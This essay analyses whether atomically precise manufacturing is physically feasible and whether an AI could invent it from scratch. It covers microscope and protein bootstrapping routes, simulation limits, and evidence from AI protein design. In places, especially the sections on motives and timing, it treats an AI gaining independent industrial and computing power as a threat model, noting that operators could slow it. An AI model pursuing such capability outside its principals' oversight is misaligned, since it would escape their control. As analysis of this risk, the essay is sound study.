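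Progress towards diamond has been slower. A theoretical study in 2008 proposed a minimal set of tools for building it, but as of 2024 Rintamaki knew of no published experiment that had directly followed up on it. Experimenters did improve the microscopes. In 2009 researchers at IBM attached a carbon monoxide molecule to a tip and obtained much sharper images of molecules. In 2014 researchers moved atoms vertically without changing the tip, which matters because a tip that changes with every operation can't repeat it. In 2016 another group made a one-kilobyte rewritable memory that stored its data in the positions of atoms.

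None of this work produced a complicated three-dimensional object. Theoretical papers from 2021 and 2023 were still about how a tip could repeatedly pick up and deposit a single atom. Rintamaki doubts both methods, because one involves pushing the tip hard into the surface and the other needs a special carbon molecule attached to the tip.

Hydrogen depassivation lithography is a more practical approach to atomic precision. Researchers cover silicon with hydrogen and use a microscope tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. Other atoms can then attach only at the exposed spots. The tip usually removes the hydrogen with an electric current, so this isn't mechanosynthesis. The method also makes patterns on a surface instead of freely shaped parts, though it could still be useful for electronics, where engineers often want a flat pattern. The American company Zyvex has developed the method, but Rintamaki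 doubts it will be competitive as a route to APM.

Experiments are still very far from producing an atomically precise factory. Rintamaki divides the work into five milestones: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object big enough to see. Experimenters had clearly reached only the first. Drexler's proposed four-million-atom arm would contain over 100,000 times as many atoms as the logo IBM made from individual atoms, and almost all of them would have to be in the right place.

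Speed would be a problem even with perfect accuracy. A microscope that placed one atom a minute, day and night, would take almost eight years to build the molecular arm, which is supposed to work 60 million times faster than the microscope. That gap may be easier to close than it looks, because the arm's moving parts would be far smaller than the microscope's. But someone still has to build the first arm with slow tools or find another way to make it.

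Accuracy matters more at this stage. If a microscope succeeded at each step 99% of the time, it would have only about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. Experimenters can inspect their work and correct some errors, but this takes time, and they can't easily reach an atom after they have built over it.

### What outside reviewers concluded

In 2006, at the request of Congress, the US National Research Council considered whether atomically precise manufacturing could work. Its report devoted four pages to the question and, according to Open Philanthropy, didn't identify any specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations. But the council concluded that the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such manufacturing systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

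Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But its discussion was brief and relied on a few sources, including the argument between Drexler and Smalley. It also seems to have mainly addressed Drexler's older idea of tiny mobile assemblers. The discussion is therefore better evidence of the field's poor reputation than of a flaw in the factory design.

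Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus. The people it interviewed generally thought that some form of APM was feasible in principle, but they disagreed about which form. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who has studied mechanosynthesis with atomic force microscopes, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that soft molecular machines could be used to develop hard ones. Open Philanthropy interviewed only five people, chosen because they knew the subject, and two of them, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, were advocates. It described its investigation as shallow and didn't assess the technical arguments itself.

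Rintamaki, a Stanford student who wanted to do the missing experiments himself, went through the book's claims one at a time. He concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower and weaker than Drexler suggested. His unfinished review covers only the first five of sixteen chapters in detail, so it stops before the chapters on energy loss, mechanosynthesis and the factory. It also contains mistakes. For example, he doubted Drexler's figure for the strength of materials after copying it with the wrong unit, which made it a billion times too high.

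Supporters agree that much remains to be done. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* begins by saying that "a great many technical challenges" must be overcome even to demonstrate feasibility. It seems reasonable to believe that some atomically precise manufacturing is possible, since experiments have achieved its simplest step and no one has found a law of physics that rules out the rest. Drexler's numbers deserve much less confidence because each depends on many untested parts.

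### What a working factory would add

If the factory worked, it would make things cheaply as well as quickly. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* predicts that the cost of manufactured goods would fall towards tens of cents per kilogram, excluding costs such as design and legal fees. This roughly fits Drexler's figures, because 1.1 kilowatts for an hour costs about 11 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Foresight expects design to become perhaps the largest remaining cost, which would favour anyone whose AI could do engineering.

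Computing would probably matter most to an AI. Drexler claimed that compact computers could perform 10²¹ instructions a second. At his figure for efficiency, this would take 100 kilowatts, and his cooling system could remove that much heat from a cubic centimetre. A computer about the size of a sugar cube could therefore roughly match the peak speed of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. The comparison is loose because an instruction isn't the same as an 8-bit operation, but the smaller computer would use about a thousandth of the electricity.

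That advantage depends heavily on friction. Rintamaki couldn't find an explicit calculation behind the efficiency figure, and he notes that researchers have since discovered more kinds of friction in mechanical computers than Drexler allowed for. Another critic argues that the energy losses must be at least 100 to 1,000 times higher than Drexler estimated. If they were 1,000 times higher, the rod computer would be only about as efficient as Rubin. Its gates would also be slower, taking about a tenth of a nanosecond to switch, whereas transistors can switch in picoseconds.

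A molecular factory could make electronic computers instead. Drexler left them out of his analysis because quantum effects make very small electronic devices hard to model, not because he thought they would be worse. Rintamaki expects that electronics could become much smaller and would probably remain better than sliding rods. If every atom were in its place, transistors would no longer vary randomly in how many foreign atoms they contained, and an AI could use devices too small for any existing chip factory to make reliably.

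## Whether an AI could and would develop nanotechnology from scratch

Even if a molecular factory is physically possible, an AI would have to invent it using existing laboratories and factories, and would need a reason to do so. Ability and motive are separate, because an AI might try for decades to develop nanotechnology and fail, or be able to develop it but have better uses for its effort.

### Making the first molecular tools

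A molecular factory could make the tools for a second factory, but to build the first, someone has to make the tools with instruments about a million times larger, or out of molecules that chemists and living cells can already produce. This is the bootstrapping problem, and there are two main proposals for solving it.

One approach is to start with a scanning probe microscope, whose sharp tip can already move single atoms in a vacuum. The tip would build a tiny, stiff arm, and that arm would build more arms. Drexler's four-million-atom arm would take almost eight years to build at one atom a minute, but the first arm could be much smaller. If Anyone Builds It mentions a later atom-by-atom sketch of a similar machine that needed only 2,596 atoms, which would take less than two days to place at the same pace.

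Accuracy would still be the main difficulty. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, even this small arm would come out right only about once in 200 billion attempts. At 99.99% per step, it would come out right about three times in four. The arm would also need power, controls and a supply of reactive fragments.

The other proposal is to start with proteins and DNA. Cells already make proteins to order and in bulk. A microgram of a medium-sized protein contains about ten trillion molecules, whereas a microscope makes one object at a time. Engineers would first design proteins that assemble themselves into larger devices. They would then use these devices to guide reactions between other kinds of molecules, and build something stiffer from the products. DNA is easier to design than protein because its building blocks pair up by simple rules, so engineers can fold a long strand into a chosen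 shape by adding short strands that stick to particular places on it.

But these molecules are floppy. An arm whose tip moves by a nanometre because of thermal motion has a calculated stiffness of only 0.004 newtons per metre, about 1/2,400 that of an arm accurate enough for mechanosynthesis. Enzymes don't need stiff arms because they surround a molecule and hold it at several points. Designed proteins could do the same, but each would carry out only one or a few reactions, while an arm could put a fragment wherever the design required.

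Yudkowsky and Soares think genomes could "almost certainly" produce tiny devices that manipulate individual atoms. But their examples of bone and wood don't show that soft molecules can make precise machines, because a cell growing bone doesn't control where each atom goes. An AI that started with proteins would also have to move the work out of water at some point, since the fragments needed to build diamond would react with water.

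| | Scanning probes | Proteins and DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | Usually in a vacuum | In water |
| Objects made at once | One per tip | Trillions |
| Stiffness of the first tools | High | Low |
| Step nobody has demonstrated | Building a three-dimensional machine part | Using soft molecules to build stiff machinery |

Slow progress since 1990 is only moderate evidence that either route is hard, because few people have tried. The early steps produce little that anyone would buy, so companies have had little reason to pay for them. An AI with its own resources wouldn't need to sell a product at every stage.

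### How much simulation can replace

If an AI could simulate molecular machines perfectly, it could do most of the inventing inside a computer. Physicists already know the laws that govern electrons and atomic nuclei in ordinary matter. But applying those laws exactly takes far too much calculation, as in Rintamaki's example of 300 atoms.

With ten points in each direction, a single electron has 1,000 possible positions. Electrons affect each other, so an exact quantum description needs a number for every combination of their positions. For *N* electrons, that comes to

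1,000^*N*

numbers. Methane, one of the simplest molecules an AI might use as a raw material, has ten electrons and would need 10^30. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only one more electron. A large, reliable quantum computer might avoid this problem, because it would represent the electrons' joint state directly.

Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks only how densely the electrons are packed at each point in space. Its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long. Nobody knows the exact formula for part of the energy, so chemists have to choose among imperfect ones. A more accurate method, coupled cluster, takes time that grows with the seventh power, so doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take 128 times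 as long.

Small errors in energy can matter a great deal. The rate of a reaction depends on the height *E* of the energy barrier it has to cross, roughly as

rate ∝ *e*^(−*E*/*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*)

Chemists usually aim to calculate energies to within about 1.7 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* at room temperature. An error of that size changes the predicted reaction rate by a factor of five. An error five times as large, which is quite possible with methods that use less computation, changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

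*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, led to a long argument about whether an AI could develop nanotechnology from scratch. One participant, who runs a molecular nanotechnology company, reported that simulations of diamond-building reactions took days or weeks and still didn't match laboratory results. They also said that the computation needed for adequate methods would grow with the seventh power of the system's size, so these methods could handle nothing larger than helium. The helium limit is an exaggeration, because chemists routinely use coupled cluster, one such method, on molecules with a dozen or more atoms. The report that simulations didn't match laboratory results is more convincing, since it comes from someone with every reason to want the simulations to work.

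An AI could partly compensate by choosing reactions with a wide margin. For an unwanted reaction to happen only once in a trillion attempts, its barrier has to be about 28 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* higher than that of the wanted reaction. If the calculations might be wrong by 10 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, the AI could accept only reactions with a calculated gap of at least 40 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*. This protects against errors in the reactions the AI has simulated, but not against reactions it has overlooked, such as a surface rearranging itself in an unexpected way.

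Computing time is another limit. Simulations that follow atoms have to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or a millionth of a billionth of a second. A protein may take a millisecond to fold, which is a trillion steps. At one second of computing per step, the simulation would take over 30,000 years. But a bond can form in a few picoseconds, or a few thousand steps, so an AI could study single reactions in detail and treat finished parts as solid blocks with known properties. Chip designers similarly simulate a transistor carefully once, then use a much simpler model of it in a circuit with billions of them.

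Learned models can be far faster than any of these methods. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence without simulating the folding process. In a comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, Yudkowsky uses AlphaFold as a warning to sceptics. He recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence was very unlikely to solve protein folding, and argues that the same kind of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold.

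This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a molecular problem is too hard for AI. But AlphaFold relied on experiments. Its strength comes from a specialised collection of data that researchers built over decades, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out. No such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI could train a model on quantum calculations instead, but the model would inherit their errors, and without experiments nobody would know how large those errors were.

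### Why the first design would probably fail

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that an AI couldn't design a new kind of self-replicating machine that worked the first time. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has measured the parts of a molecular factory. The essay claims that an AI would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how each prototype failed, not that it would never succeed.

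Even ordinary engineering depends on measurement. One commenter quotes Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*, in which he observes that no one calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up, or pull on a sample until it breaks. The commenter meant this as encouragement, because engineers built good bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. But those engineers relied on stone and steel that someone had already tested.

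The sharpest disagreement is about how much an AI could learn from existing data. In the argument over diamondoid bacteria, one participant imagined 10,000 of the best engineers with perfect memory, a billion years to think and 10^30 computer operations, but no useful experiments. The participant gave them perhaps a 40% chance of developing nanotechnology. The person who runs the nanotechnology company gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

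The comparison understates how predictable chemistry is, because a century of published experiments has taught us a lot about how atoms bond, while no past observation reveals the number of hidden fingers. But the 40% is only a hunch, and 10^30 operations is a generous allowance. A 100-megawatt data centre full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would take about 45 years to perform that many at its peak speed, and that speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for most quantum chemistry.

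Supporters of fast development don't need to claim that an AI could skip experiments altogether. If a project takes *R* rounds of work, one after another, and each round takes some time to design, build and test, then

total time = *R* × (design + build + test)

Suppose a human team needs 100 rounds, each with ten days of design and twenty days of building and testing. The project would take a little over eight years. An AI that designed instantly would still need five and a half years, so faster thought alone wouldn't help much. If it also cut building and testing to five days, the project would take 16 months. If it then tested enough designs at once to need only 30 rounds, the project would take five months.

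Nobody knows the real values, but the example shows that most of an AI's time savings would come from better experiments rather than quicker thinking. Equipment therefore matters, and the person who runs the company says no laboratory could start the relevant work without years of preparation. An AI couldn't run a thousand tests at once if nobody had built the microscopes for them. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* predicts that leading human laboratories will be needed for at least several more years, but acknowledges that flexible factories and capable humanoid robots could eventually remove that need.

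### Designed proteins and their success rates

Protein design probably provides the best current evidence on how well an AI can design working molecules with few experiments. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported on proteins that its Claude models had designed to stick to 15 chosen targets, mostly other proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives overall success rates of more than 20% in laboratory tests, with little human involvement after the first instructions, though rates for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. The results come from the company that sells the models, and other researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively.

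A 20% success rate is excellent for finding one useful protein but far too low for building a complicated machine in a single attempt. If a device needed ten new proteins, and each design had an independent 20% chance of working, all ten would work the first time only about once in ten million attempts. But if a laboratory could test the parts separately, it could try 30 designs for each protein in a single round of 300 tests and have about a 99% chance of finding a working version of all ten.

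So parallel experiments can replace a great deal of foresight, as long as the parts can be tested separately and at least one design works for each part, unlike the target for which every design failed. But sticking to a target is one of the simplest things a protein can do. A part of a molecular builder would also have to move, release what it was holding, and repeat this reliably.

Enzymes are closer to machines. A team led by Jennifer Doudna used AI to design a new protein that can bind to and cut DNA, according to Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena*. It belongs to a natural family of DNA-cutting enzymes, so the designers had many working examples to learn from. The enzyme can be programmed with RNA, but the RNA determines only where it cuts.

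The vaults that Anthropic has studied, which are hollow, barrel-shaped protein particles, are nearer in size to a molecular factory's machinery. The team searched about 15 billion protein sequences for bacterial and viral relatives of the vaults in animal cells and chose 44 to test. Dir.bg's *Anthropic използва Claude, за да разкрие непозната структура на бактериален протеин* reports that fifteen produced usable protein and that seven of those assembled themselves into vault-like particles. The particle the team studied most closely consists of 96 copies of the same protein and is about 54 nanometres long. Judging by its weight, it must contain roughly 1.3 million atoms, about a third as many as Drexler's arm.

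Large, precise molecular objects can therefore assemble themselves without anyone placing the atoms. But the particle is an empty shell of identical pieces, and most of its structure came from natural selection. The team did make the space inside about 20% larger by adding two repeated segments to the protein.

The same project gives some idea of how much AI can speed up laboratory work. Purifying the particles used to take about three days. The team developed a method that took 90 minutes, and Claude helped choose the equipment and improve the procedure. The first complete structural model was ready in 34 hours instead of several weeks. But Claude once suggested an additive that interfered with the experiment and delayed the team by two weeks.

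In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Leonard Rome, who helped discover vaults and now advises the project, said it was difficult to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. Another scientist thought the work relied at least as much on ordinary experiments as on AI. The results had not yet been peer reviewed.

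### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that it credited much more directly to its AI. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had set 950 AI agents to look for unusual versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, the agents had picked out 3,500 examples, which they narrowed to the 20 most interesting. One agent had noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

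Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said that the finding was essentially the same as his own unpublished work. His team had spent four years on it, and he had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. Anthropic denied training Claude on users' transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

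The dispute bears on how independently Claude worked, but it makes little difference to the bootstrapping problem. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion groups of natural proteins. Even if Claude did all of it alone, it found a system that already existed in nature, and nobody yet knows what that system does. A molecular builder would contain machinery that appears in no database, so an AI couldn't find it by searching.

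People also did the physical work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic’s Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that human scientists perform all of the work in its laboratory. The company says it is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that biology will need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost instinctively, and that "we aren't really close".

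Elani's point applies more to the microscope route than to the protein route. Testing 300 proteins means repeating the same few steps 300 times, which suits fairly simple laboratory machines. Preparing a microscope tip, checking its shape and replacing it after a collision are much more like the work Elani describes. An AI that had to rely on automated laboratories in the near future would probably make faster progress with proteins, even though that route starts further from a machine that can build in diamond.

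### Robots first or nanotechnology first

An AI that could develop nanotechnology might still start with robots. Forethought mostly expects robots to come first and machines to shrink gradually until they reach the molecular scale. Each smaller generation would be useful in itself and help pay for the next, whereas a project aimed directly at a molecular factory might produce nothing useful for years.

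The gradual path probably has a gap, though. A lathe one-fifth the normal size still works by cutting metal, but no lathe can cut away a single atom, and bonding chosen atoms together requires chemistry. Chipmaking methods could let an AI make features as small as a few nanometres. Below that scale, it would face the same bootstrapping problem as an AI that had skipped the earlier steps.

An AI would have much better equipment for developing nanotechnology once an industrial explosion had begun. Forethought notes that some technologies may not advance quickly before then because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for experiments, and nanotechnology could easily be one of them. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* says that an AI needs vast computing power to design nanotechnology, but needs nanotechnology to get that computing power. An AI could avoid this problem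 by using ordinary chip factories to make far more chips, which requires no nanotechnology.

An AI would develop nanotechnology first only if it became extremely capable through software alone, then finished its molecular experiments before companies had built many robot factories. This could happen, because factories also take years to build, but the experiments would have to go unusually well in laboratories designed for other purposes.

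An AI could develop nanotechnology while expanding ordinary industry. Suppose industry doubles every six months, and the AI spends 5% of all output on nanotechnology research for five years. In today's world economy, that would be more than $5 trillion a year. Industry would double 9.5 times in five years instead of ten, so the research would delay growth by only three months. The order of events would then depend mainly on which project finished first.

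### When the research would pay

Research that takes few resources can still be a waste if its results come too late. The world now uses about 18 terawatts of power, and 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 10,000 terawatts. If energy use doubled each time industry did, it would reach that level in about nine doublings. After that, faster factories would have little room left to expand on Earth.

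The table shows how much sooner an economy would reach that limit with nanotechnology if molecular factories grow as large as the rest of industry in two or five years and the whole economy then doubles every week.

| Doubling time of ordinary industry | Time to reach the limit without nanotechnology | Time saved if ready after 2 years | Time saved if ready after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9.1 years | 7 years | 4 years |
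| 6 months | 4.6 years | 2.5 years | None |
| 4 months | 3 years | 1 year | None |

Getting ready would take longer than inventing the first machine, because the machinery would then have to multiply. One gram of molecular machinery that doubled every week would take almost a year to become a billion tonnes.

So the faster ordinary factories can copy themselves, the less an AI gains from developing faster ones. The table probably overstates the speed of ordinary industry, because it leaves out the slow conversion of the present economy, which Binder modelled. A slow start would give nanotechnology research more time to produce useful results.

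An AI might also want nanotechnology to make its computers more efficient. Once it had used most of the available energy on Earth, it could get more computing power there only by computing more efficiently. If molecular computers used a thousandth as much electricity as present chips, switching to them would increase computing power as much as ten further doublings of industry. This motive would get stronger as growth slowed down. The AI would have it even if nanotechnology arrived late, provided there was no easier way to make equally efficient computers.

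An AI might also want nanotechnology so that it could rely on fewer suppliers. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that promotes diamond-building factories, proposes a machine that would run mainly on hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane, along with electricity, cooling and small amounts of a few other elements. A robot factory has to buy many of its parts, so this machine would have a large advantage for anyone whose suppliers might refuse to sell.

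Competition could make the research worthwhile even when the table shows no saving. Two countries or companies might each prefer to leave nanotechnology alone, yet fund it because each fears that the other will get it first. The AI also might not be the one who decides. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that an AI would need its operators' help with the experiments, so they could delay nanobots by years if they wanted to and had a little cooperation from the rest of the world.

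### Living things as builders

Engineered organisms might give an AI some of the benefits of nanotechnology without a molecular factory. Cells already copy themselves from simple ingredients without a worldwide supply chain. The proposal to breed fly-sized creatures and merge them into large "biorobots" relies on this ability. Its proponent argues that several objections to nanotechnology don't apply to this approach, since the basic machinery already works in living things.

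Designing such a creature may be no easier than designing a molecular factory. One critic replied that accurate simulations of biology would require so much understanding that superintelligent AI would come first. Even then, the AI would have to search an immense number of possible designs for one that might not exist. The proponent thought that an AI near the human level could manage, given enough simulated time and computing power, but neither offered a calculation.

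Experiments support the critic for now. *Собрать и объяснить* (Троицкий вариант, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers tested almost 300 AI-proposed variants of a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. The virus has only 5,386 letters of DNA and 11 proteins, and it relies on a bacterium for most of the work of copying itself. The bacterium's genome is about 850 times longer. If each virus-length stretch of that genome had the same 5% chance of working, a complete redesign would have essentially no chance of succeeding in one attempt. An AI would have to change a working organism piece by piece and test it as it went.

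A small change might be enough for some purposes. Industry already grows microbes in tanks to make chemicals, and an AI could use faster-growing ones to supply plastics or the raw materials for molecular machinery. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* objects that cells would need to form a communication network to be of much use to an AI, and that developing one would take a lot of research. This is a serious problem for organisms that have to cooperate in the open, but ordinary pumps and sensors could control microbes in a tank.

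Unlike machines, living builders also mutate as they reproduce, and a cell that loses an engineered function usually grows faster than its neighbours if that function used much of its energy and materials. After the fifty or so doublings between a gram and a billion tonnes, cells without the function might have replaced those with it, so an AI would need to keep restarting from a fresh stock. It would still need chip factories, because no known organism makes anything like a computer chip.
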